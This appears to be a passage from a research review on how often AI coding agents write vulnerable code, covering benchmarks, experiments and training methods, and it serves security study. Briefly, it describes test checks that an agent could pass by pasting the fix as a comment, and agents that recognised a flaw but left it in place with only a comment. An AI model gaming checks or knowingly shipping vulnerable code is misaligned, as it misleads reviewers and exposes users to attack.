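Some professionals delegate carefully. Between August and October 2025, Huang and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers use agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the developers chose. Nine, all working within their own field, reviewed every change the agent made. The typical participant had the agent carry out only about two steps per prompt. In an accompanying survey of 99 developers, respondents said they modified the agent's code about half the time. None considered agents suitable for fully autonomous work.

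Three of the 13 people were working outside their field and did not necessarily read the code. They watched what the agent was doing and tried out the result, and two turned down outside packages it proposed to install. One of the three was building a login system and checked it through the user interface, which may not reveal a missing security check. This is only one person, but it suggests that review may be weakest where people rely on an agent for knowledge they lack.

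The study probably overstates how carefully people usually check. Participants knew researchers were watching, and the researchers recruited most of them through personal networks. For the survey, the team emailed 4,141 GitHub users with an interest in AI projects and analysed 99 responses. The study also used models from 2025, when agents could not yet take on the longest tasks they handle now. Because it included only one round of observations, it cannot show whether people have since become less careful.

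Evidence of a trend is harder to find. Sun and colleagues write that developers review agents' changes "at a decreasing rate", but the figures that follow in their introduction cover use, not review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compares merged pull requests by agents and by people in public Python projects up to November 2025, including how they were reviewed, and finds mostly small differences.

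Surveys by security companies can't fill this gap. In a 2023 survey by Snyk, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, 76% of respondents considered AI code more secure than human code. Companies like Snyk gain customers if buyers conclude that developers are overconfident, and they choose which questions to ask and which results to publicise. Surveys of security staff also can't show how often changes cause trouble, because staff see the flaws that reach them but not the changes that caused none, so their answers mostly record what they worry about.

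Two older experiments tested whether AI help makes people write less secure code, with partly conflicting results. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people five security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting text and querying a database. Of the 47, 33 could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model unrelated to today's agent of the same name, and 14 had no assistant. On the database task, 36% of the assisted group wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. The assisted participants were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote safer code.

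*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) studied 58 computer science students who wrote a shopping-list program in C, some of them with an AI assistant that proposed code as they typed. The assistant made little difference to security, as students who used it produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% above that of students without it.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. Perry and colleagues' tasks required security decisions, such as how to encrypt a message, and a participant could accept a bad answer that appeared to work. The students writing C mostly had to handle memory correctly, which is easy to get wrong with or without help. Chance may also matter, since the 7% in Perry and colleagues' control group was one person out of 14.

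Both experiments used models that are now obsolete, and their participants were still putting the program together themselves. An agent's user instead receives a finished change and has to notice what is wrong or missing. Neither experiment measured how many flaws people find when they review a finished change, and the test with dangerous commands did not either. The catch rate for agent-written code therefore remains the least certain number in the release formula.

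## Benchmark tests of the code that models and agents write

It is easier to measure how often a model writes flaws than how often reviewers catch them. Researchers measure the former with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic marking. The best agents now produce working code on about nine benchmark tasks in ten, but on the broadest recent benchmark, at most a quarter of their solutions both worked and withstood attack.

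### How a secure-coding benchmark works

A benchmark task specifies what a program should do, but not whether it must do it safely. For one task in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed a file from a Java web application and had six agents rewrite it. The file attaches storage to a server by running the system command `mount` on folder paths that users enter. The agents received a 322-line specification that describes this behaviour in full but never mentions security.

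Each agent's version then went through two sets of hidden tests. The functional test used 12 checks to see whether the service worked. The security test made three attacks, in which it saved a folder path ending in a semicolon and a second command, then triggered the mount. All six versions passed the functional test. Four agents had passed the folder paths to the system as separate arguments, so the system would treat the semicolon as part of the folder name. The other two, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, had put the whole command, including the paths, into one line of text for a shell to interpret, so the shell would also run the attacker's command.

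The joint score is the share of tasks on which a solution passes both tests. For n tasks, let Fᵢ be 1 if solution i passes the functional test and 0 if it fails, and let Sᵢ be the same for the security test. Then

joint score = (F₁S₁ + F₂S₂ + … + FₙSₙ) / n

A score for security alone would reward broken code, because a program that does nothing is hard to attack. Wu and colleagues checked for this by submitting an empty solution for each of 762 candidate tasks. Eight earned credit, mostly because the attacks failed when the service could not start. The team discarded the scenarios those tasks came from.

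A functional score alone can be just as misleading. Kimi-K3 attempted all 450 tasks in the final benchmark, and 411 of its solutions (91.3%) worked, the highest functional score of the six agents. But only 74 solutions passed both the functional and security tests, giving it the lowest joint score of the six (16.4%). The other 337, or 82% of its working solutions, were vulnerable.

### Copilot and the Veracode series

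*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) reports the best-known early result. Hammond Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot complete short programs in C and Python, then checked the completions for flaws with the static analyser CodeQL and by hand. About 40% were vulnerable, according to Wu and colleagues. Pearce and colleagues had picked tasks where security mattered, so this figure does not measure the share of all Copilot's code that was vulnerable, although people often repeat it as if it did.

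Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, has repeated the same test since July 2025, so its results can be used to track change over time. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. In each task, a model completes a single function from a comment that says what the function should do, with no instruction about security. Veracode's own static analysis tool then checks the code for known vulnerabilities.

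The resulting pass rate measures only security. Veracode reports that nearly all the code is syntactically valid, but not whether it does what the comment asked. Because nobody tries to exploit the code, a failure is strictly a security smell, meaning a pattern that suggests a vulnerability but doesn't confirm one.

The average pass rate was 55% in both the first edition and the spring 2026 edition. It was 56% in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in the summer, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the best model at 68%. In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain in the series, to an average of 62%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) breaks down the October results by type of flaw, and the table compares them with two earlier editions.

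| Pass rate | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Mean of these four | 49% | 49% | 50.4% |
| Average that Veracode reports | 55% | 56% | 62% |

In log injection, an attacker uses input to write false entries into a program's log. Veracode attributes the split in scores to how much of the program a model has to consider. A model can avoid SQL injection just by building the database query in a familiar, safe way. For the two types with low scores, it has to follow a user's input through the program to where it ends up. The test may exaggerate this weakness, because some applications clean their data outside the function the model is completing.

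The overall average depends heavily on this choice of flaws. A model that always avoided the two easy types and never avoided the hard ones would score 50%, and six of the eleven models in Veracode's summer edition scored 50% to 53%. Perfect results on the easy types would have raised the summer average by less than eight points. The average could therefore stay flat even if models made real progress on many other kinds of flaw that Veracode doesn't test. It also gives log injection the same weight as SQL injection, although stealing a database usually does far more damage than falsifying a log.

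Veracode's published figures are also inconsistent. Each of the four types of flaw has the same number of tasks, so the mean of their averages should equal the overall average. Vonk noticed that it doesn't in the October edition and found no explanation. In the summer edition, large models averaged 53% and medium and small ones 51%, yet the overall average was 56%. The breakdowns must cover a different set of models from the overall average, or weight them differently. If the breakdowns include many older models, they would barely change even if the newest models improved a lot.

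If Veracode kept the same mix of tasks, the top scores suggest that the best models have improved on the hard flaws, where the average model seems stuck. Even if Claude Opus 5.5 passed all 40 tasks on SQL injection and cryptography, it would have to pass 46% of the other 40 to reach 73% overall, far above the average rates of 18% and 12.6%.

But the best models scored nearly as high a year earlier. The October announcement gives the previous high as 68%, whereas Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in October 2025. The new high is only one point above that, a difference of less than one task out of 80. The six-point rise in the average is also hard to interpret, because Veracode tested 11 models in the summer and 18 in October, and part of the rise may come from adding stronger models.

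### Tests of agents on larger tasks

The models in Veracode's tests write one function and stop. An agent's code could be safer because the agent can attack it before finishing. Several benchmarks now give agents larger tasks and test the resulting code by running it.

BaxBench has agents build the server side of a web application from scratch, and AutoBaxBench has more tasks of the same kind. SusVibes and SecureAgentBench, also known as SecureVibeBench, instead use existing projects whose developers once fixed a vulnerability. The agent must reimplement the affected feature, and the security test checks whether the old flaw comes back. Wu and colleagues' LSCBench is also based on past vulnerabilities, but varies how much of the project the agent has to write. The details below come from Wu and colleagues' comparison and from *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which used several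 of these benchmarks to test a training method.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | How it tests security |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 392 | Six | Expert-written attacks on the running application |
| AutoBaxBench | 560 | Six | Security tests and attacks on the running application |
| SusVibes | 186 | Python | Tests derived from the original fix |
| SecureAgentBench | 105 | C and C++ | Replays the original attack and adds static analysis |
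| LSCBench | 450 | Seven | Attacks on the running program |

These tests can also misjudge code. Wu and colleagues found a SusVibes test that checks whether the code calls a particular helper function, so it might fail a solution that is secure in another way. They also found that many of the ready-made tests they had planned to use for LSCBench searched the source code for certain words, and an agent could have passed some of these by adding a comment. They rewrote the tests to attack the program from outside, and confirmed that vulnerable code still failed when it contained the text of the fix as comments.

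In 2026, Ilya Kabanov tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. Checkmarx, which sells security software, funded the work and said it had no influence on the design or conclusions. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation of models. They wrote code that was both working and secure for only 24% to 36%. For each model, at least about 57% of the working solutions therefore contained the flaw being tested for.

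LSCBench, the most detailed of these benchmarks, starts from 150 scenarios, of which 115 come from public CVE records. Security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from vulnerabilities in their own companies' software. Each scenario has three versions. In the function version, the agent fills in one or more missing functions. In the file version, it rewrites whole files. In the repository version, it rebuilds a large part of the project, up to about 8,000 lines. The reference code for the missing part averages 155, 1,782 and 4,120 lines respectively.

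Five models ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-Sol ran in Codex. Each had one attempt per task, no internet access and up to 500 steps. The researchers work at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, whose Qwen team supplied the computing power. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came third, although it had also drafted the specifications and helped write the tests, which could have given it an advantage.

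| Model | Functional score | Joint score | Vulnerable share of working solutions | Joint, function | Joint, file | Joint, repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% | 22.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% | 22.7% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% | 24.7% | 17.3% | 22.0% |
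| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% | 22.7% | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% | 18.0% | 12.0% | 19.3% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's functional score is far below the others, but its working solutions are about as secure as those of Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3. It loses points on the joint score mainly because more of its code doesn't work. Claude Fable 5's score may slightly understate its ability, because Anthropic's safety filters stopped some of its attempts. Many of the scores also depend on the models not being told to think about security. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised the joint scores of three of the four models that Wu and colleagues retested by 16 to 22 points.

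### Whether larger tasks lead to less secure code

Larger tasks made it harder to produce working code. All six functional scores were lower for repositories than for functions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 84% to 61%. In Wu and colleagues' figures, the joint scores rose for three models and fell for three, although they write that the scores stayed flat or rose for every model. GPT-5.6-Sol gained nearly 11 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost almost 7. The average joint score over the six models barely changed, from 21.7% for functions to 22.7% for repositories.

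Among working solutions, the secure share rose from about 23% to 28%. This could be a selection effect, because the repository tasks that agents completed may have been the easier ones. Wu and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 52 scenarios in which all six models produced working code at every size. In these, the average joint score still rose from about 25% to 29%, although GLM-5.3's fell. They suggest that existing code around a gap makes an agent more likely to recreate the original vulnerable design, whereas an agent that builds a whole module can choose a safer one.

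However, larger programs could still have more vulnerabilities in total, because LSCBench measures only how often an agent avoids one particular mistake. The security test checks for the same historical flaw in all three versions. The repository version has about 27 times as much new code as the function version, and the test doesn't count any other flaws in those thousands of extra lines.

Agents were also inconsistent. Claude Fable 5 produced a working and secure solution at all three sizes in 18 of the 150 scenarios, and at one or two sizes in another 39. Getting a feature right once is therefore weak evidence that an agent will get it right in the next project.

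### Which flaws agents avoid

In LSCBench, agents did best on memory safety, with a joint score of 34% averaged over the six models. Typical defences include checking that a list isn't empty or that an index lies inside a block of memory, which a careful programmer does anyway to make the code work. Path and file handling, the category that includes the charity's flaw, came next at 24%. In the six file upload scenarios, 93.5% of attempts worked and 27.8% were also secure, so 70% of the working upload features were vulnerable.

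The worst scores were for server-side request forgery (2.4%), where an attacker gets a server to fetch something it should not, and for exposing private information (0.7%). One of these tasks is based on LocalAI, an application for running AI models. The agent has to write a function that fetches the contents of an address, which may point to a file on the server. The real fix checks that the file is in the models folder. All six agents left out this check, so an attacker could read the server's password file.

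This supports the premise that flaws tend to occur where the request leaves requirements unstated. The specification for LocalAI doesn't define which files the function may read, and careful coding can't reveal it. It is debatable whether this is a failure of coding skill, since an experienced programmer might guess the rule, ask about it or write the same function. The low scores therefore partly measure how well agents infer the owner's wishes, which users also need them to do if nobody else will think about security.

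The results also show that a rate for one type of flaw in one benchmark is a poor guide to results elsewhere. Models passed more than 80% of Veracode's SQL injection tests, but the joint score for SQL injection in LSCBench was only 19.4%. Models did very badly on cross-site scripting in Veracode's test, yet in LSCBench agents scored higher on it than on SQL injection, at 31.5%. The two benchmarks use different models, tasks and detection methods, and LSCBench's figures are uncertain because it has only eight scenarios on SQL injection and six on cross-site scripting. But a simple database query is clearly an easier test than a feature in a real project where somebody has already made the same mistake.

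Different models often failed on the same tasks. None of the six produced a working and secure solution for 252 of the 450 tasks, whereas all six would have missed only about 107 if their successes had been independent. This suggests that models share many blind spots, which could limit how well one company's model reviews another's code. Wu and colleagues emphasise that at least one model succeeded on 44% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the best single model. A second model could therefore still help. A model may also recognise a flaw in someone else's code even if it would have made the same mistake itself.

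### From benchmark scores to everyday code

None of these scores is an introduction rate for ordinary work, because researchers choose tasks on which a mistake is likely. If each change offers at most one opportunity for a vulnerability, then

introduction rate = share of changes that offer an opportunity × share of opportunities that the agent gets wrong

A benchmark measures how often a model introduces a vulnerability when a task gives it the opportunity, but not how often everyday changes offer that opportunity. Claude Fable 5 introduced one in 72% of its working solutions. If one everyday change in 50 offered a comparable opportunity, its introduction rate would be 1.4%, and if one in five did, the rate would be over 14%. The 72% figure may also be too high for everyday code, since Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured CVEs with complicated fixes in large projects.

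The scores also can't show whether agents are worse than human programmers. The researchers built LSCBench from 150 scenarios in which the original code failed the security test, so the original programmers would score 0%. Claude Fable 5 scored 25%, but this doesn't mean it is better than people, because the benchmark leaves out all the features that people got right. A fair comparison would give programmers the same specifications as the agents, also without mentioning security.

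Another approach is to look for flaws of any kind in ordinary applications that agents were asked to build. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a small study of this kind by DryRun Security, which sells code-review software. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each worked on a web application for tracking children's allergies and a browser racing game. Their instructions described realistic products and included no security guidance.

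The agents submitted 30 pull requests, and DryRun's own tool found at least one vulnerability in 26 of them. It reported 143 issues over 38 scans, but only 53 remained in the six finished versions. The agents may have fixed some, or overlapping scans may have counted the same issue more than once. The 53 also include problems that predate the agents' work. The first scan of the web application had already found nine issues, and Codex's version of it ended with eight.

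The 87% rate for pull requests is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws the agents left behind. These pull requests were also large, each adding a feature such as player accounts, and DryRun didn't report attacking the applications or comparing the agents with human programmers. The agents made the same mistakes. In all three versions of the game, the server checked who was logged in for ordinary requests but not for the live connection that the game also used. Every code base contained a function to limit repeated requests, which helps to stop password guessing, but no agent had connected it to the application. DryRun tested only two applications, too few to show how common such omissions are, but they occurred with models from three companies.

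Benchmark scores also leave out any later scanning or review. If those steps caught 80% of the flaws in Claude Fable 5's working solutions, the vulnerable share would fall from 72% to about 14%. If they caught 20%, it would fall to about 58%. Wu and colleagues also switched off the tools that let agents ask the user questions, so an agent could not ask, for example, which files LocalAI may read.

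## Experiments on what makes an agent write a vulnerability

Benchmark scores show how often agents write vulnerable code, but not why. To find causes, researchers give agents the same task while changing one thing at a time, such as the surrounding code, the prompt or the model. In these experiments, agents copied flaws from nearby code, and rewording a request could cut how often a flaw appeared by more than half or nearly double it.

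### Copying flaws from existing code

Sun and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested whether agents copy vulnerabilities that a project already contains. In one experiment, agents built the server side of 24 small web applications, such as a form builder and an auction tracker, in each of four programming frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks. The project folder also held up to five finished applications that the new one did not need. In one condition, these existing applications had flaws of types that the new one could also have. In another, the researchers had repaired those flaws, and in a third, the folder held no other applications.

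In the other experiment, agents filled gaps in five established C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed code from places that had once had a memory-safety flaw, and described what the missing code should do without mentioning the flaw. They made 20 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the check that prevents the flaw. Every task included the similar code, because an agent needs the rest of the project to fill the gap.

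One pair comes from OpenSC, a program for smart cards, where the missing code builds the path to a file on the card. Another source file in the project does nearly the same job for a different card. GPT-5.6 Sol read that source file in both versions, but it checked that the path stayed within its block of memory only when the source file had the same check.

Both experiments used a joint score, as the benchmarks do. A web application had to pass every functional and security test, whereas a C or C++ project only had to build and survive an input known to trigger the original flaw. Each agent made three attempts at every web task and five at every C or C++ task.

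The table shows how the neighbours changed the web scores, in percentage points. Some entries follow from the published averages and are approximate.

| Agent | Insecure neighbours vs none | Secure neighbours vs none | Secure vs insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +3 | about 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

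In C and C++, insecure similar code lowered the agents' success rate by an average of 35.4 percentage points compared with secure similar code. The researchers tested five agents in these languages, adding Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the gap ranged from 25 to 49 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, succeeding in 91% of attempts beside secure code and 42% beside insecure code.

Chance can't explain a gap of that size on these tasks, but it might explain some of the smaller web results. Each agent made 288 attempts per condition, so a difference of about 4 points for one agent would not be surprising even if neighbours had no effect. The 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours is better evidence than the 3.4-point drop. Chance is also a less likely explanation because all three agents' results moved in the expected direction, and both effects grew when the researchers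 told agents to match the existing style and raised the number of neighbours from one to five.

A further test suggests that agents copy specific mistakes rather than just becoming careless around bad code. When the flaws in the neighbouring code were of types that the new application could not have, scores changed little and in no consistent direction.

### Why existing code matters more in C and C++

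The headline figures, 3.4 and 35.4, measure different things. The 3.4 figure compares insecure neighbouring code with none, while the 35.4 figure compares it with secure neighbouring code. The like-for-like comparison is 7.8 against 35.4, which is still a large difference.

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the agent depends on the existing code. An agent filling a gap in FFmpeg has to study the surrounding functions, whereas an agent building a new web application can ignore the code around it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differ in language, type of flaw and scoring, so they don't isolate this cause.

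The scoring probably matters. A web application can fail because an unrelated feature doesn't work or because it has a flaw that no neighbour has. If 40% of attempts would fail for these reasons, the neighbours can affect only the other 60%. In C and C++, an attempt fails only if the project doesn't build or the one target flaw appears, so the neighbours can affect nearly the whole score.

The researchers also chose C and C++ tasks where the project already contained similar code to copy. For each of 804 past vulnerabilities, they searched the rest of the project for such code. They found it for 253, reviewed about 50 of those by hand and kept 20. The 35.4-point estimate of the effect of copying therefore applies to tasks where an agent has similar code to copy. Many everyday changes have no such template, and 20 pairs from five projects are too few to show how much the effect varies between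 code bases.

### Instructions about existing code

Agents copied insecure neighbouring code more when told to follow a project's conventions, an instruction many developers give. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours rose from 4.5 to 9 points, and the gaps in C and C++ grew to between 39 and 55 points. The instruction also led agents to copy more good practices from secure neighbours.

Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the C and C++ gaps. But in the web tasks, agents given this warning also benefited less from secure neighbours than agents told to match the style. The warned agents seem to have relied less on existing code altogether, without getting better at telling safe code from unsafe code.

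A general request to follow good security practice also helped, but every agent still had a gap of 11 to 32 points with either instruction. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the security request raised the score from 42% to 68% when similar code in the project was insecure. Repairing that code instead, without the security request, raised the score to 91%.

### Whether copying compounds

If agents copy flaws, each copy could become a template for the next. Sun and colleagues warn that the least careful contributor could then set the standard for everyone, including the best agents. They measured only one step of this copying, but their figures are enough for a rough calculation.

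Suppose that new code is vulnerable with probability p when the agent copies from secure code, and that copying from vulnerable code adds g to this. If the agent picks its template at random and a share x of the existing templates is vulnerable, then

chance that the new code is vulnerable = p + g × x

The share stops changing when new code is vulnerable as often as old code, which happens at

x = p / (1 − g)

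For GPT-5.6 Sol, p is about 9% and g is about 49 points if every failed attempt counts as vulnerable. The vulnerable share of the code then settles at about 18%, twice what it would be without copying. Copying multiplies the long-run share by about 1.5 with the average C and C++ gap, and by less than 1.1 with the average web gap. In this model, copied flaws are copied again, but the vulnerable share levels off. If half of a project's templates were vulnerable, only about a third of its new code would be, so the share would fall, although the number of flaws would still rise as the project grew.

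Agents may not pick templates at random, though. If they follow whichever pattern is more common, a project could stay mostly secure or mostly insecure. With the same figures, about 9% of new code would be vulnerable in the first case and 58% in the second. A few careless early changes could then affect a project's security for years. The experiment compared only secure with insecure templates, so it can't show which model is closer to the truth. Neither model includes review or repairs, which would lower the totals.

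Other experiments have followed agents over several changes, mostly without isolating the effect of copying. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 sequences of three tasks from real Python projects. Agents did each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes. The gap disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests and the next task was not already solved. Agents' working code was therefore no harder to build on than the developers' code, but their failures remained because nobody asked them to fix earlier work. The study did not test security, but a vulnerability that passes every functional test would be even easier to leave in place.

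Older models did make code less secure when they edited it repeatedly. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) put code through ten rounds of changes and found that vulnerabilities accumulated, with more appearing in later rounds. Even when the prompts focused on security, only 27% of rounds made the code safer on balance. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025), an agent using GPT-5 wrote correct and secure code 53% of the time when it received the whole task at once. This fell to 25.7% when the task grew over several requests, partly because more of the code did not work.

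### Replaying past mistakes

Deng and colleagues selected 70 flaws that agents had introduced from their audit of deployed applications, covering seven of the eight causes they had identified. For each flaw, they restored the code to its earlier state and asked an agent for the same feature. They then checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

The baseline was a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6-Terra, the middle model of its family, in a standard harness. Each of the other seven configurations changed one thing. The experiment ran each configuration three times per flaw, for 210 runs per configuration and 1,680 in total.

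| Configuration | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Request for production-ready code | 23 | 11.0% |
| Harness with added security guidance | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request to review the changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 96 | 45.7% |

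Every configuration was tested on the same 70 flaws, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the differences between rows. The large effects are also unlikely to be due to chance. Asking for production-ready code, without mentioning security, more than halved the vulnerability rate, which suggests that the agent could often write the safe version but didn't when given the short request.

The most surprising result is that the detailed technical prompt caused more flaws, since careful users might expect detail to help. Deng and colleagues conclude from the agents' traces that the agents followed the technical instructions literally and used less judgement, but the experiment does not establish that this was why the flaws increased. The prompts added technical detail but never named the relevant security requirement, so the result does not contradict the earlier benchmark finding that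 explicitly asking for secure code helps.

Some of the other differences are tiny. Asking for well-structured code prevented the flaw in only six more runs than the baseline, and asking for a review prevented it in only four more. The strongest model did worse than the middle one by a single run, which is too small a difference to show whether more capable models have stopped improving on these flaws. Results for individual causes are weaker still. For flaws that an earlier instruction had explicitly asked for, the production-ready prompt raised the rate from 8.3% to 25%, but that is an increase from only one run in twelve to three.

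The 25.7% baseline also doesn't show how much newer agents have improved, because the researchers chose cases in which an agent had already made the mistake. Even the same agent would avoid some of those mistakes on a second try. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and configuration, three identical runs gave differing results.

Variation between runs can hide real effects in small studies. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) gave agents project instructions that discouraged safety checks. They used 36 tasks, with one run per agent and condition, and compared 204 pairs of runs, one with the instructions and one without. In 30 pairs, only one run was secure, and in 15 of those it was the run with the bad instructions. The instructions may be harmless, or they may do moderate damage that a study of this size can't detect.

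Deng and colleagues recorded only whether the old flaw returned, so their experiment could miss new problems that a prompt causes. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, looked for such side effects by having Claude Code and Codex each build 100 web applications twice, with and without a paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph cut scanner findings from about 20 to 13.5 per application, and high-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. But with the paragraph, the agents also added about twice as many outside packages, and high-severity warnings about those packages rose from 198 to 344.

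The agents added some packages that served no purpose. In one group of applications without users or accounts, they added a login or session package in 95% of cases with the paragraph and 45% without it. They apparently treated protections such as secure cookies as features to build. The scanner findings are unconfirmed, and much of their overall fall came from simple settings such as missing security headers, so the study is better evidence of the side effect than of how much safer the applications became.

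### Recognising a risk and acting on it

Agents often recognize that their code is unsafe, or can do so when asked. After three agents had written vulnerable C and C++ code, Sun and colleagues asked each one, in separate copies of the conversation, whether the code contained any bugs and why it had written the code that way. They also checked how often agents had warned the user about the flaw without being asked, using a larger set of runs.

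| Agent | Named the flaw when asked | Said it had followed similarly flawed code | Warned the user unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

On average, agents named the flaw in 69.9% of cases and cited other code as their reason in 76.5%. They may have noticed the flaw only when asked, since a question about bugs prompts an agent to look for them. The researchers also didn't ask about secure code, so they did not measure how often agents would report a flaw that isn't there. Agents can make up plausible reasons afterwards, but the controlled comparison supports the reason they gave, since changing the other code changed what they wrote.

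In the replay experiment, Deng and colleagues read the traces of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned and found that the agent had named the risk, unprompted, in 90 of them (20.7%). It often left a comment or a warning instead of fixing the problem. The agent may have been able to recognise the risk in more runs, because this count includes only those where it said so.

A separate review step might put this knowledge to use, but how someone asks for it seems to matter. Asking for a review in the original prompt barely reduced the flaws in the replay experiment, whereas a direct question afterwards exposed most of the flaws in the C and C++ code. The experiments used different flaws and mostly different models, so a direct test would have to compare both kinds of review on the same code.

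Fixing a vulnerability in one session does not teach an agent to avoid the same type of flaw in the next. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) showed Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code a failing security test, and the agents repaired the flaw in 85.7% of cases. On later tasks in new sessions, they wrote the same type of flaw 26.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the original flaw. When the repair was still in the conversation, the agents made far fewer mistakes on a variant of the same problem, but no fewer on a different problem where the same type of flaw was possible.

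Guo and colleagues also gave agents all 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles, which left the rate at 24.2%, too close to 27.5% to count as an improvement. One relevant principle, reworded for the kind of code at hand, lowered it to 16.7%, and instructions for the exact task lowered it to 6.9%. The agents therefore needed to know both the general principles and where they applied. The study had only 14 sequences of tasks, and all three agents ran on the same model, Qwen3.6, so other models may behave differently.

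Telling agents which type of flaw to avoid doesn't always help either. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), agents given this warning before they started wrote slightly more secure solutions, but also broke some that would otherwise have worked.

### Training agents to write secure code

Training could make agents follow secure habits without users having to ask. In the SecureVibe project, which involved Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, Wang and colleagues first compared how stronger and weaker agents worked. On tasks that both completed, the less secure agent was less than half as likely to plan and test for the relevant risk. In GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, security testing of any kind was associated with slightly less secure code, but testing for the relevant flaw was associated with more secure code. These are correlations, and harder tasks might produce both more testing and more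 failures.

The team trained Qwen 3.5 35B, a fairly small open model, on 1,648 examples. Some showed ordinary coding, and others showed coding with the risk named. The rest taught the model to identify risks from a feature request or to write security tests. The team then trained it further in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted tasks and received 1 point for working, secure code, 0.5 for working but vulnerable code, and a penalty for broken code. In the hint-guided method, the team gave a copy of the model hints about the flaw and used that copy to guide the original, which received no hints.

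The sets of 78 and 140 tasks below do not come from the training benchmarks, and each task involves at least one type of flaw absent from training. The share of working code that is secure can be calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Working and secure: original | Reinforcement learning | Hint-guided | Secure share of working code: original | Reinforcement learning | Hint-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
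| AutoBaxBench, 420 held-out tasks | 18.5% | 33.9% | 32.9% | 55% | 67% | 70% |
| PatchEval-Gen, 100 held-out tasks | 13.3% | 14.0% | 15.3% | 23% | 23% | 26% |
| SusVibes, 78 tasks | 7.7% | 15.4% | 19.2% | 38% | 46% | 50% |
| BaxBench, 140 tasks | 10.7% | 17.9% | 13.6% | 34% | 45% | 34% |

Part of the improvement comes from the models writing more code that works. On the BaxBench tasks, hint-guided training raised the joint score by nearly 3 points, but the share of working code that was secure did not change. Reinforcement learning did raise that share on the same tasks. On SusVibes, the hint-guided model solved 15 of the 78 tasks securely, compared with 6 for the original model. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is only nine tasks. The gains were smallest on PatchEval-Gen, where agents add features to real projects.

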